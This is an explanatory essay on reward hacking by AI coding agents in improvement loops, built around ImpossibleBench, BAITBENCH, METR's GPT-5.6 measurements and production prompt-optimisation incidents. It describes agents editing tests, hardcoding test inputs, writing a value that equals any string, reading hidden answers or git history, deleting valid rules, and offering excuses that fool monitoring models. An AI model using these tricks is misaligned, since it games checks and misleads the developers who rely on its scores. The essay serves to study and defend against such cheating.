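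Prasad and colleagues ran seven agents 180 times each. Two language models classified 57.1% of the final programs as reward hacking. The rate was 83% on the task with repeated customers, 73% on the one with near-copies and 16% on the one with coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate (76%) and Kimi K2.5, which logged no experiments in over half its runs, had the lowest (21%).

It is debatable whether all of this counts as passing tests without doing the task. In half the runs, the agents had instructions to optimise the public score and no warning about leakage. Averaging a customer's past values is also a normal modelling technique. In the other half, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts, and the rate was still 54%.

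The equivalent in REVIEW.md would be a line such as "changes to the payments module usually mishandle refunds", if that were true of the 50 cases but not of the module in general. The agent could add such a line without changing the scorer or opening a forbidden file.

### Code that works only for the visible tests

In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 large programs, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The specification also required the combinations, so a correct program would pass both sets.

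The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored far lower on the hidden ones. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies. Large gaps were more common in large programs. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only a fifth of the variation.

One of the three strategies keeps the version with the best visible score, as a keep-or-revert loop does. It stopped the typical gap from growing much during the search but didn't eliminate the gap. With Codex, it produced the largest gap of the three strategies.

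Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that tries and fails to make the features work together produces the same gap as one that never tried. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused part of the gap. Other cases were clearly reward hacking, such as a "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of the test inputs. The distinction hardly matters to a team deciding whether to use the program, because the visible score was misleading either way.

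### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete. Its standard measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time people need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

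METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, the model submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it counted such attempts.

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
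|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates are so far apart because the model cheated on several of the long tasks, which provide most of the information about a long time horizon. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success assumes an ability that nobody observed, and leaving it out removes the most useful data. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

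The same problem affects any score an agent gets. Suppose the REVIEW.md loop ends with 40 passes out of 50, and the team discovers that the reviewer had opened the answer file in five of those passes. The pass rate is 80% if the five count as passes, 70% if they count as failures, and 78% (35 of 45) if the team excludes them. The file started at 70%, so whether it improved depends on the rule. The team should choose the rule before the run, and it has to inspect some of the passes, because nobody would know to look for the five from the total alone.

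### ImpossibleBench

To count cheating, researchers must decide which passes were illegitimate. Many studies have a language model judge this by reading the agent's reasoning afterwards, a practice that *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) criticises. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided the problem by giving agents tests that no honest solution can pass.

The researchers started with programming problems from LiveCodeBench and software issues from SWE-bench, and had a model alter the tests so that they contradicted the task description. The "one-off" version changes one expected value. For example, if the description implies that a function returns 2 for some input, the test requires 3. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds a contradictory copy, so an ordinary program can't satisfy both. The researchers told the agents to follow the description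 and leave the tests alone. An agent can pass only by violating these instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

A badly altered test could still be possible to pass, so for the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test against the original correct solution and an empty one, and dropped the tests that either passed. This left 349 tasks in each version. The LiveCodeBench set has 103.

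GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated 50% of the time and OpenAI's o3 49%. These models are now more than a year old, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current models cheat, and the comparisons between safeguards are more useful.

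The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the instruction not to. GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler methods that a rule against editing test files wouldn't cover. Some solutions recognised the test's inputs and returned the expected answers. Others counted how often the test called a function, so that the same input could give two different results. In one solution, GPT-5 wrote a value that compares as equal to any piece of text, which satisfied two contradictory tests at once.

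### Instructions not to cheat

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. All four forbade changes to the tests. The loosest asked the agent to implement the function and pass all the tests. The strictest asked it to examine the tests critically, to stop and explain if one contradicted the description, and not to shape the code to fit the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The stricter wording had no significant effect on the unaltered problems.

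Strict wording helped much less on SWE-bench tasks, where an agent has to work through many files. GPT-5's cheating rate was 66% with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one, while Opus 4.1's was 55% and 50%.

In *BAITBENCH*, the rule against shortcuts lowered the average cheating rate by 6.2 percentage points. Most of that drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points. Four of the seven agents showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate was 8 points higher with the rule. Prasad and colleagues also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it, but the rate was 56% with or without this request.

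The agents usually recognized the problem and cheated anyway. In runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents had shown awareness of it at least 88% of the time, for example by naming the shortcut. Better explanations in the prompt are therefore unlikely to help much.

*Shortcutting the Fix* (2026) is more encouraging. It studies agents that solve software issues by copying the answer from the project's Git history, from later versions of the code or from memory. Telling three open-weight models to write original solutions sharply reduced the copying, with little effect on how many issues they could solve. The paper recommends isolating the agent as well.

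One possible reason for the mixed results is that the prompts differ in whether they give the agent an acceptable alternative to cheating. With ImpossibleBench's strictest prompt, an agent that stops and explains the faulty test has done what the developer asked. In *BAITBENCH*, an honest agent gets a worse score in a loop whose stated purpose is to improve the score. A goal prompt for REVIEW.md resembles the *BAITBENCH* case unless the team explicitly says that an honest 76% is acceptable.

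### Locking the scorer and hiding cases

Limits that the agent can't override are more dependable, though each covers only some forms of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. With read-only tests, the agents did as well on unaltered tasks as before. This stopped most of the cheating by Opus 4.1, which relied on editing tests, but it didn't stop solutions that recognised the test inputs. The agents in *BAITBENCH* likewise couldn't change their scorer, and most of their programs exploited the data instead.

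In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can run a scorer in its workspace any number of times. A separate evaluator in an isolated container then recomputes the result on data the agent can't reach. A developer could copy this setup, which gives the agent the feedback it needs to make progress while the developer relies only on the isolated result.

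The REVIEW.md team also has to isolate the reviewer from later Git history. If the 50 code changes come from the team's own repository, that repository probably contains the commits that fixed the defects. A reviewer that runs `git log` could find each answer without opening the eval folder. The evaluation should use copies of the repository whose history ends at the change under review.

The team could also have a second model review what the agent did. In ImpossibleBench, this caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%, and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. Some agents gave convincing excuses. One task was to replace two outdated database settings, and the altered test expected the old value to take precedence when a user supplied both old and new. The agent wrote code to do that and described it as backward compatibility, and the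 monitoring model accepted this explanation. An edit to REVIEW.md is much shorter than a change across several source files, so it should be easier to review, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Letting the agent stop

An agent is more likely to cheat after failed attempts. In ImpossibleBench, letting agents submit several times and see which tests had failed raised their average success on unaltered SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and raised their cheating rate on tasks with conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

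Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Performance on the unaltered tasks fell a little, presumably because agents sometimes gave up on tasks they could have solved.

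The prompt that produced the 54% figure already included an instruction to stop if the agent found a faulty test, but the harness kept returning the agent's work with a list of failures. The rate fell only when stopping ended the run. A goal command also sends the agent back to work, so an instruction to stop may have little effect unless the harness ends the run when the agent stops.

Claude Code's "impossible" verdict can end a run in this way, but the evaluator, as Anthropic describes it, can recognise a contradiction only if Claude explains it in the conversation. If an agent works around a faulty test without saying so, the evaluator has no reason to stop the run. In Codex, the working model can set "blocked" itself, but only after an obstacle has persisted for three turns, which leaves two more turns in which it might find a way to cheat. ImpossibleBench tested neither product's goal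 command, so the size of the benefit in these products is unknown.

The goal written earlier for REVIEW.md lets the agent stop if the script can't run or 15 attempts have failed. It has no provision for a case that is simply wrong, such as a "known defect" that the developers later decided was correct behaviour. The team could add:

```
If the expected defect in a case is not a real defect, stop and report
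the case. Do not write a rule to make it pass.
```

### Judges inside feedback loops

Well before goal commands existed, two studies showed that a loop can produce reward hacking without training the model. In February 2024 Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues published *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. In one experiment, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement. Engagement rose, but the tweets also became more toxic, which the goal didn't mention.

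In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (July 2024), Pan, He and colleagues tested whether repeated editing brings essays closer to the stated goal. A model edited 23 college application essays over five rounds each, while a second copy of the same model rated them and suggested changes. Human annotators rated the essays with the same rubric, without seeing the earlier versions.

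With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's ratings rose and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The two sets of ratings agreed well only on grammar and punctuation. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which saw one essay at a time and none of the discussion, gave ratings close to the human ones. So taking part in the loop had changed the judge's ratings, and they weren't simply the result of generosity toward essays written by a model.

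The gap was clear when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was no longer statistically significant when they saw different numbers. It was smaller with GPT-4. The models are old and the task is subjective, but the result matters when choosing a completion judge. Codex audits its work in the same thread where it did the work, and Claude Code's evaluator also reads the conversation. If a model has to rate how useful the reviews are, it is safer to show it a few reviews in a fresh session, without the agent's account of how it improved them.

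More recent work has found similar effects in loops that rewrite prompts, where the output is a set of instructions that an agent will reuse.

### Gaming written into the instructions

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats reusable prompts separately from single conversations because a misleading instruction in a reusable prompt can affect a whole class of later answers. The paper analyzes its framework mathematically but includes no new experiments on language models.

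The best evidence on the question comes from the same author's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), which describes several months of automatic prompt rewriting in production for contract analysis, compliance review and ratings of code quality. Three incidents show how such a loop can select a bad instruction.

In a compliance task, a judge model checked whether the agent's explanation of a problem matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser, which had not been told what the judge favoured, added an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of the judge's favoured terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying problems.

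Another loop was meant to improve the instructions of a model that rates code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The model then returned text without ratings, and the harness filled in a 3 for each missing rating. A constant 3 was slightly closer to the human ratings than the model's original scores (an average error of 0.92, down from 0.96), so the loop chose the placeholder rubric.

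In the third case, a data-processing bug had marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the scorer counted this as a mistake. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the prompt. One wrongly labelled case could get a good rule deleted from REVIEW.md in the same way.

Wahi's safeguards include a test case that no agent can pass honestly, which applies the idea of ImpossibleBench to a team's own suite. The original case was an accident in a suite of 47 contracts, and it required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Some agents still scored 47 out of 47 because they had found saved results containing the answers. In a clean environment with no tools, the score fell to 68.1%. Losing the tools may explain part of the drop, but the agents could hardly have passed the impossible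 case honestly.

For REVIEW.md, the team could add a test case that pairs a clean code change with an answer key listing a plausible defect the code doesn't have. A pass would suggest that the reviewer had seen the answers, or that it lists so many problems that it hit this one by chance. The case should go in the hidden set, because an agent that could see it and had permission to report faulty cases would rightly report it and stop.

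Wahi also uses simple programs to reject an edit if it is too large, tells the agent to read files, or breaks the expected output format. A model reviews the remaining edits but can't overrule these checks. In roughly 50 rounds, the safeguards stopped 13 edits or results. Six were edits that the reviewing model had approved but that then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total of 13 is a little uncertain because it includes the empty rubric, which only a human audit caught, according to another passage.

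The reviewing model is still useful for deciding whether a rule is general. A rule passes Wahi's test if it would remain correct after someone replaced every case in the suite. "Check values at the edge of a permitted range" passes, and a list of the 50 known defects fails. A rule that contains a specific number can also pass if the number comes from a published standard and not from the failed cases.

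Most of the rounds needed no intervention. In the largest suite, with 100 cases, one optimisation run raised the score by 11.1 points on the 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases.

This evidence is thin. A single author collected it using one family of models on internal systems that nobody else can examine. Most suites had fewer than 20 cases, and each score came from one run. Wahi recorded failures as they came up and didn't search for them systematically, so the report can't show how common they are.

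Only a few other results concern gaming in reusable instructions or code. The security-audit loop described earlier produced prompts containing hints about known vulnerabilities, and an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine disabled its detector in code that its descendants inherited. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) shows that a deliberately planted rule can enter a skill file with little change in test accuracy (169 passes out of 200, against 171 for a clean file). None of these studies measures how often an ordinary goal run writes a harmful rule into a file like REVIEW.md.

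The experiments on cheating during a run can't fill this gap, because some of the safeguards that work there don't carry over. The table shows how those safeguards apply to four ways the invented team's score might rise.

| Why the score rose | Would a locked scorer prevent it? | Would new cases expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted failed cases | Yes | Yes |
| REVIEW.md lists the 50 known defects | No | Yes |
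| REVIEW.md tells the reviewer to flag everything | No | Only if some of the new cases are clean changes |
| REVIEW.md adds phrases that the scoring model favours | No | Only with a different scorer or a human reader |

The last two rows are the most troublesome because the score would not drop on new code changes. But both instructions would appear in REVIEW.md, where a developer who read the new lines before merging would probably notice them.

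## Reports from loops in use

Several developers and companies have published accounts of improvement loops they run in their own work. These accounts can show that something happens and how, but not how often, because people seldom write about a loop that did nothing interesting. They also rarely compare the loop with the same work done without one, and some of the writers sell the models or agents they describe. METR (2026) classed the best-known loop, Karpathy's autoresearch, as anecdotal evidence on how much agents speed up AI research.

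### autoresearch

In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. The agent may edit only train.py, which contains the model and the training code. It must not change prepare.py, which contains the scorer. A person writes and revises the agent's instructions in program.md.

Each attempt trains the model for exactly five minutes, so the agent can make about 12 attempts an hour, or 100 in a night. The scorer measures how many bits the model needs per byte of validation text, and fewer is better. According to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent's instructions in program.md are to commit a change that improves this figure, undo one that makes it worse, and never stop to ask a person. This is a keep-or-revert loop without a target. Karpathy describes no technical barrier to changing prepare.py, but a person can easily check afterwards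 whether the agent changed anything outside train.py.

Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports a run in which the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and found 20 that helped. With that many attempts, some changes could have seemed to help only by luck, so Karpathy applied all 20 to a larger model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent had worked on a 12-layer model and that the changes cut the training time of a 24-layer one from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. *nanochat*, the description of Karpathy's larger project, defines this time as how long a machine with eight GPUs needs to train a model that beats OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a benchmark called CORE. The gain therefore held on a model twice as deep and on a measure that the agent hadn't optimised. This is good evidence for the 20 changes together, though some may have contributed nothing.

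On the project's leaderboard, three earlier improvements made between 29 January and 4 March 2026 had saved 0.13, 0.15 and 0.74 hours. The agent's 20 changes saved 0.22 hours, more than either of the first two but much less than the third, which came from switching to a different training dataset. In the published version of autoresearch, the agent isn't allowed to edit prepare.py, which protects the scorer. That file also contains the code that downloads the data, so an agent that followed the rules couldn't have made that switch.

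Kahn also reports that some people objected that Karpathy had mostly rediscovered AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from earlier experiments. To settle which is stronger, someone would have to give the agent and the older methods the same number of training runs.

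Other people have used the same design on other code. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, said that a model trained on company data improved by 19% through 37 overnight experiments. According to Willison, Lütke also used a variant on Liquid, Shopify's template software, and reported that Liquid then processed templates 53% faster. Outsiders can check only the Liquid figure, because that code is public.

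In these experiments, the agent improves the code while a person improves the instructions. For the invented team, train.py corresponds to REVIEW.md, and program.md to IMPROVE.md. Karpathy suggests that people could refine program.md to find the version that gives the fastest progress, but a whole night of experiments gives only one result for one version. The published gains show that an agent can improve a program against a fixed score, but they are little evidence of whether it could write a better program.md.

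### Warp's loop for review instructions

Warp, a company that makes a terminal and coding environment, had nearly the same problem as the invented team. Its engineers complained that its code review agent made unhelpful comments. Rewriting the prompt by hand helped but took too much work, and each engineer's feedback was lost when the session ended. *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (Segner, 2026) describes the solution, which uses two skills. A base skill contains the instructions for reviewing code. An improver skill runs on a schedule, compares the agent's suggestions with people's responses, and proposes a small edit to the base skill.

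The published example comes from an agent that sorts incoming bug reports and requests:

1. The agent labelled an issue but left off "ready to spec", which means that contributors can start writing a specification.
2. A maintainer commented on the issue, explaining which label he expected and why.
3. The improver later ran a script that collected recent issues with feedback.
4. It proposed a rule to apply the label when an issue describes a real problem, even if the exact design is still open.
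5. It submitted the rule as a pull request, with a description of the feedback behind it.
6. A person reviews and merges such a request, and the next run uses the new rule.

A test suite could have recorded the missing label as a failure, but the agent would have had to guess the reason, which the maintainer gave in a comment. Zach Lloyd, Warp's founder, says that a little detailed feedback from a senior engineer can be worth more than many quick ratings. He also advises including the reasons for principles, so that the agent can apply them to cases nobody anticipated.

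Anthropic published this account, and Warp is an Anthropic customer. The article claims that any agent with such a loop gets better over time, but gives no before-and-after figures. Warp suggests measuring progress by the time taken to merge changes, the number of contributors and the cost. All three could change for reasons unrelated to the skill, such as a new model or a busy month.

### Tuning a prompt against a test suite

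Flow AI's *Closing the loop* describes a run in which Claude Code edited another agent's prompt. The company had built an agent that turns requests such as a price increase into structured plans. The agent's prompt was more than 550 lines long, and the agent passed about 99% of attempts on 21 test cases. An engineer asked Claude to shorten the prompt without making the agent less reliable, using at most five evaluation runs.

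Claude's first edit removed 42 lines and looked reasonable to the engineer, but in a quick test of a few cases, one that had passed reliably now failed, so Claude restored the lines. More cautious edits shortened the prompt by about 14%, and the quick tests still passed. The full suite then showed a slightly lower pass rate, and Claude asked whether to spend more on a repair, drop the changes or accept the lower pass rate.

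The quick tests ran at most five cases once each, which makes small losses hard to detect. Suppose an edit lowers one case's chance of passing from 100% to 80%. A single run of that case will still pass four times out of five, while five runs will include at least one failure about two times out of three. The full evaluation ran all 21 cases five times each, for a total of 105 complete agent runs. Even with that many runs, one or two extra failures could be due to chance.

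The engineer also found that Claude sometimes wrote its own code to read the results and misread a field. The engineer added fixed scripts and required Claude to use them, which made the improvised code rarer but didn't eliminate it. Errors like this are one reason a program should compute the score that decides whether an edit stays.

The developer behind *Teaching Agents to Improve Themselves*, whose loop rejected prompts containing answers, reports that it raised the score of a security-audit system from 66% to 81% overnight. The score, called F1, combines the share of known vulnerabilities that the agent found (recall) with the share of its reports that were correct (precision):

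F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Chart data in the page's revision history shows the scores for each version of the prompts:

| Version | Training F1 | Test F1 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 66.4 | 64.0 | 2.4 |
| v1 | 72.2 | 68.5 | 3.7 |
| v1.1 | 85.1 | 71.0 | 14.1 |
| Prompts with answers (rejected) | 99.3 | 52.1 | 47.2 |
| v2 | 81.3 | 73.2 | 8.1 |
| v2.1 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 7.9 |

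The advertised rise from 66% to 81% matches the training scores. On the test benchmarks, the same version's score rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, a gain of 9 points rather than 15. The post also gives a drop from 33 to 18 points in the gap between training and test scores, which doesn't fit the chart. A gap of 18 would also break the loop's rule against gaps above 15. According to the page, Claude models helped draft and polish the text, which may explain the mismatch. The loop caught the obvious cheating, but the post still overstated the remaining improvement.

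The edits are more believable than the totals. Over 20% of some agents' tool calls were redundant, and other agents had reported findings after reading fewer than five files. Instructions to avoid repeated reads and explore more widely would make sense on any code base.

F1 would also help with REVIEW.md because it penalises false alarms. The three invented files, with 2, 5 and 20 comments per review, have F1 scores of about 47%, 27% and 9%. The 20-comment file scores lowest, but the 5-comment file also scores below the starting file, even though it was worth more under the costs assumed earlier. A standard formula like F1 fixes how much false alarms count, and the team may weigh them differently.

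*Self-Tuning Context* describes a similar project by Mitko Vasilev, a chief technology officer who runs an agent on a 20-year-old code base. The agent attempts real tasks and writes an account of what went wrong. An optimiser then rewrites the skill file and keeps the changes that improve the results. Old code is promising for this because it may contain undocumented surprises, such as a service that reports success when it has failed. The post gives no results for Vasilev's own loop.

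### Corrections from people and scores from a suite

Human corrections and a fixed score tend to miss different mistakes. Developers can complain about a useless comment because they see it, but they usually don't notice a missed defect until it causes trouble. The score for REVIEW.md counts missed defects but not useless comments. If the team relied only on complaints, the agent might learn to write a few agreeable comments and overlook more defects.

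New work also keeps producing corrections, so the agent isn't optimising against the same 50 cases every week. Corrections can cover things that are hard to score, such as tone or a local naming convention. But they come slowly, and some are wrong or contradict each other. Warp advises assuming that some feedback will be wrong, limiting whose comments count, and giving the agent enough context to check them.

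A fixed test suite can compare two versions of an instruction file overnight and show which cases a new rule has broken. This is harder to do with developers' comments. Complaints may fall after an edit because that week's code changes were easier, or because the developers stopped bothering to comment.

The invented team could use corrections to decide what to change and the suite to check that the change did no harm. Suppose developers complain that the reviewer suggests variable names that break the project's conventions, and the agent proposes a line explaining the convention. The pass rate will probably stay at 70%, so under a strict keep-or-revert rule the agent would remove the line. A better rule for this kind of edit is to keep it if a maintainer approves it and the pass rate doesn't clearly fall.

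### Tests that passed while the feature failed

*Codex Desktop repeatedly loses the original acceptance goal after compaction*, a user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a long task in which passing tests hid a broken feature. Codex had written hundreds of tests and cited the number that passed as progress, but the feature failed when the user finally tried it in the real application.

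The user then read the tests, which replaced the search service with a fake one and the model's answers with prepared text. None of them contacted the application. One test had "live" in its name but used the same fakes. The tests confirmed that the parts were connected as Codex had assumed, but not that a person would get a correct answer.

The user blames compaction, the step in which Codex replaces old messages with a summary. Stored records for 15 tasks showed 912 compactions, and the user believes that recent findings from reviewing agents gradually displaced the original aim. That may be right, but the records don't show what each summary kept. The user couldn't publish them because they contain private code. The post concerns long Codex tasks in general. A /goal run keeps the exact objective in a database, which should help Codex remember it but wouldn't fix a fake test.

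The user proposed a permanent record listing the objective, the checks it requires and the status of each. Another forum member pointed out that, in a later version of the idea, the same Codex that did the work could still write "passed" into the record. A person, or a program that Codex can't edit, would have to write that instead.

The invented team could have this problem if its script scored saved reviews instead of new ones. It could easily check by running the suite once with REVIEW.md empty and once with an instruction in the file to approve everything. If the second run still scores 70%, the score doesn't depend on the file.

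Jarred Kenny, a developer who builds such loops, warns in *Building Autonomous Goal Loops That Deliver* (2026) that a screen can look complete while storing nothing, and that a scorer can "reward behavior no user wants". More turns then produce more of that behaviour at a lower price. His harness sends a request that a person wrote or approved, through the same interface a customer would use, and checks what changed in the system. If the agent under test is part of the product, it starts with a fresh conversation, because it might otherwise succeed by using knowledge that no customer would supply.

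Kenny also assumes the agent may attack the scorer. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

A goal can also produce poor results without an attack. Trail of Bits, which works with OpenAI on the project it describes, asked Codex to find bugs in zlib, a widely used compression library. Codex kept returning to the same part of the code. When the engineers added a coverage requirement to the goal, Codex pursued coverage and did a poor job of finding bugs. They got much better results by giving each promising area its own session and leaving one more session free to explore. This supports the earlier suggestion to give the REVIEW.md agent two successive goals, first to find more defects and then to write fewer comments.

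### What a person can catch in an edit

Warp and Flow AI both require a person to approve changes before they take effect. Kenny uses three levels of permission. The agent may change "free" files without approval. It may only suggest changes to "propose" files, and a person decides whether to accept them. It can't change "frozen" files, which include the approved requests, the scoring rules and the existing checks. The invented team could freeze the evaluation folder and let the agent edit REVIEW.md freely on a separate branch, but require a person's approval before the new version reaches other developers.

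Human review works well for instruction files because the edits are short and in plain language. A maintainer would probably object to a list of 50 specific defects, even if it improved the score.

Some harmful edits look sensible, though. Flow AI's engineer thought removing 42 lines looked fine, and only a test showed that it did harm. A reviewer also can't tell by reading whether a reasonable new line will make the agent miss something else. Each edit therefore needs both a human review and a run of the test suite. A pull request for REVIEW.md could include the new line, the failure or comment that prompted it, and the test cases that now pass or fail because of it.

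Review gets harder as the file grows. *Self-Tuning Context* includes a criticism from Claude that after 50 automatic rewrites, a skill file may be a pile of rules whose reasons nobody remembers. A maintainer can't judge whether such a rule is still needed. Recording the reason for each edit, as Warp does, should help, and so should occasionally deleting old rules to see whether any case fails. None of these accounts reports how many proposed edits people rejected or how many bad ones they approved, so we don't know how well human review catches bad edits.

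### Targets above the honest ceiling

A test suite with wrong answers gives unreliable scores, even with a protected scorer and careful reviewers. OpenAI found many faulty tests in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI isn't a neutral judge, because its own models compete on these benchmarks, but it also had to withdraw its own advice.

In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve them consistently. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were missing from the description. For example, one test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another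 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, and the other 418 were sound, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the required parameter from a later version of the software. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had seen more of the answers in training.

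OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then retracted that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers found 249 broken tasks, and an agent-based check supervised by a researcher found 200. For about 69 of the 249, the reviewers' main complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

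Most of the remaining 180 or so had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that were misleading or left out a requirement. If an agent can't pass any of those without cheating, the ceiling is about 75%. The best score had reached 80.3%, about 36 tasks above that. The estimate is rough because many tasks had more than one fault. The extra passes aren't necessarily cheating, since a model can guess a function name from the style of the surrounding code, but they don't show that the model can do more of the work described.

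A target above the ceiling does more damage in a loop than in a published ranking, because the agent keeps editing until it reaches the target. Suppose 12 of the invented team's 50 "known defects" are not real defects. The starting file fails all 12 and passes 35 of the 38 sound cases. A perfect, honest reviewer would score 38 out of 50, or 76%, and could not reach the 80% target.

The agent can still make up to three honest gains. After that, only edits that make the reviewer report a defect that isn't there can raise the score, so a strict keep-or-revert loop discards every other edit. For instance, one faulty case may expect a complaint about a missing check that the developers left out on purpose. An agent that trusts the answer key could, without intending to cheat, add a rule to report every missing check of that kind. The reviewer would then pass the case but raise false alarms in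 many later reviews.

The team can avoid this by having developers read the 15 failed cases before it chooses a target. They should also read some of the passes, since a test that accepts poor work will record it as a pass. If they remove the 12 faulty cases, the starting file passes 35 of 38, or 92%, and the team may not need the loop.
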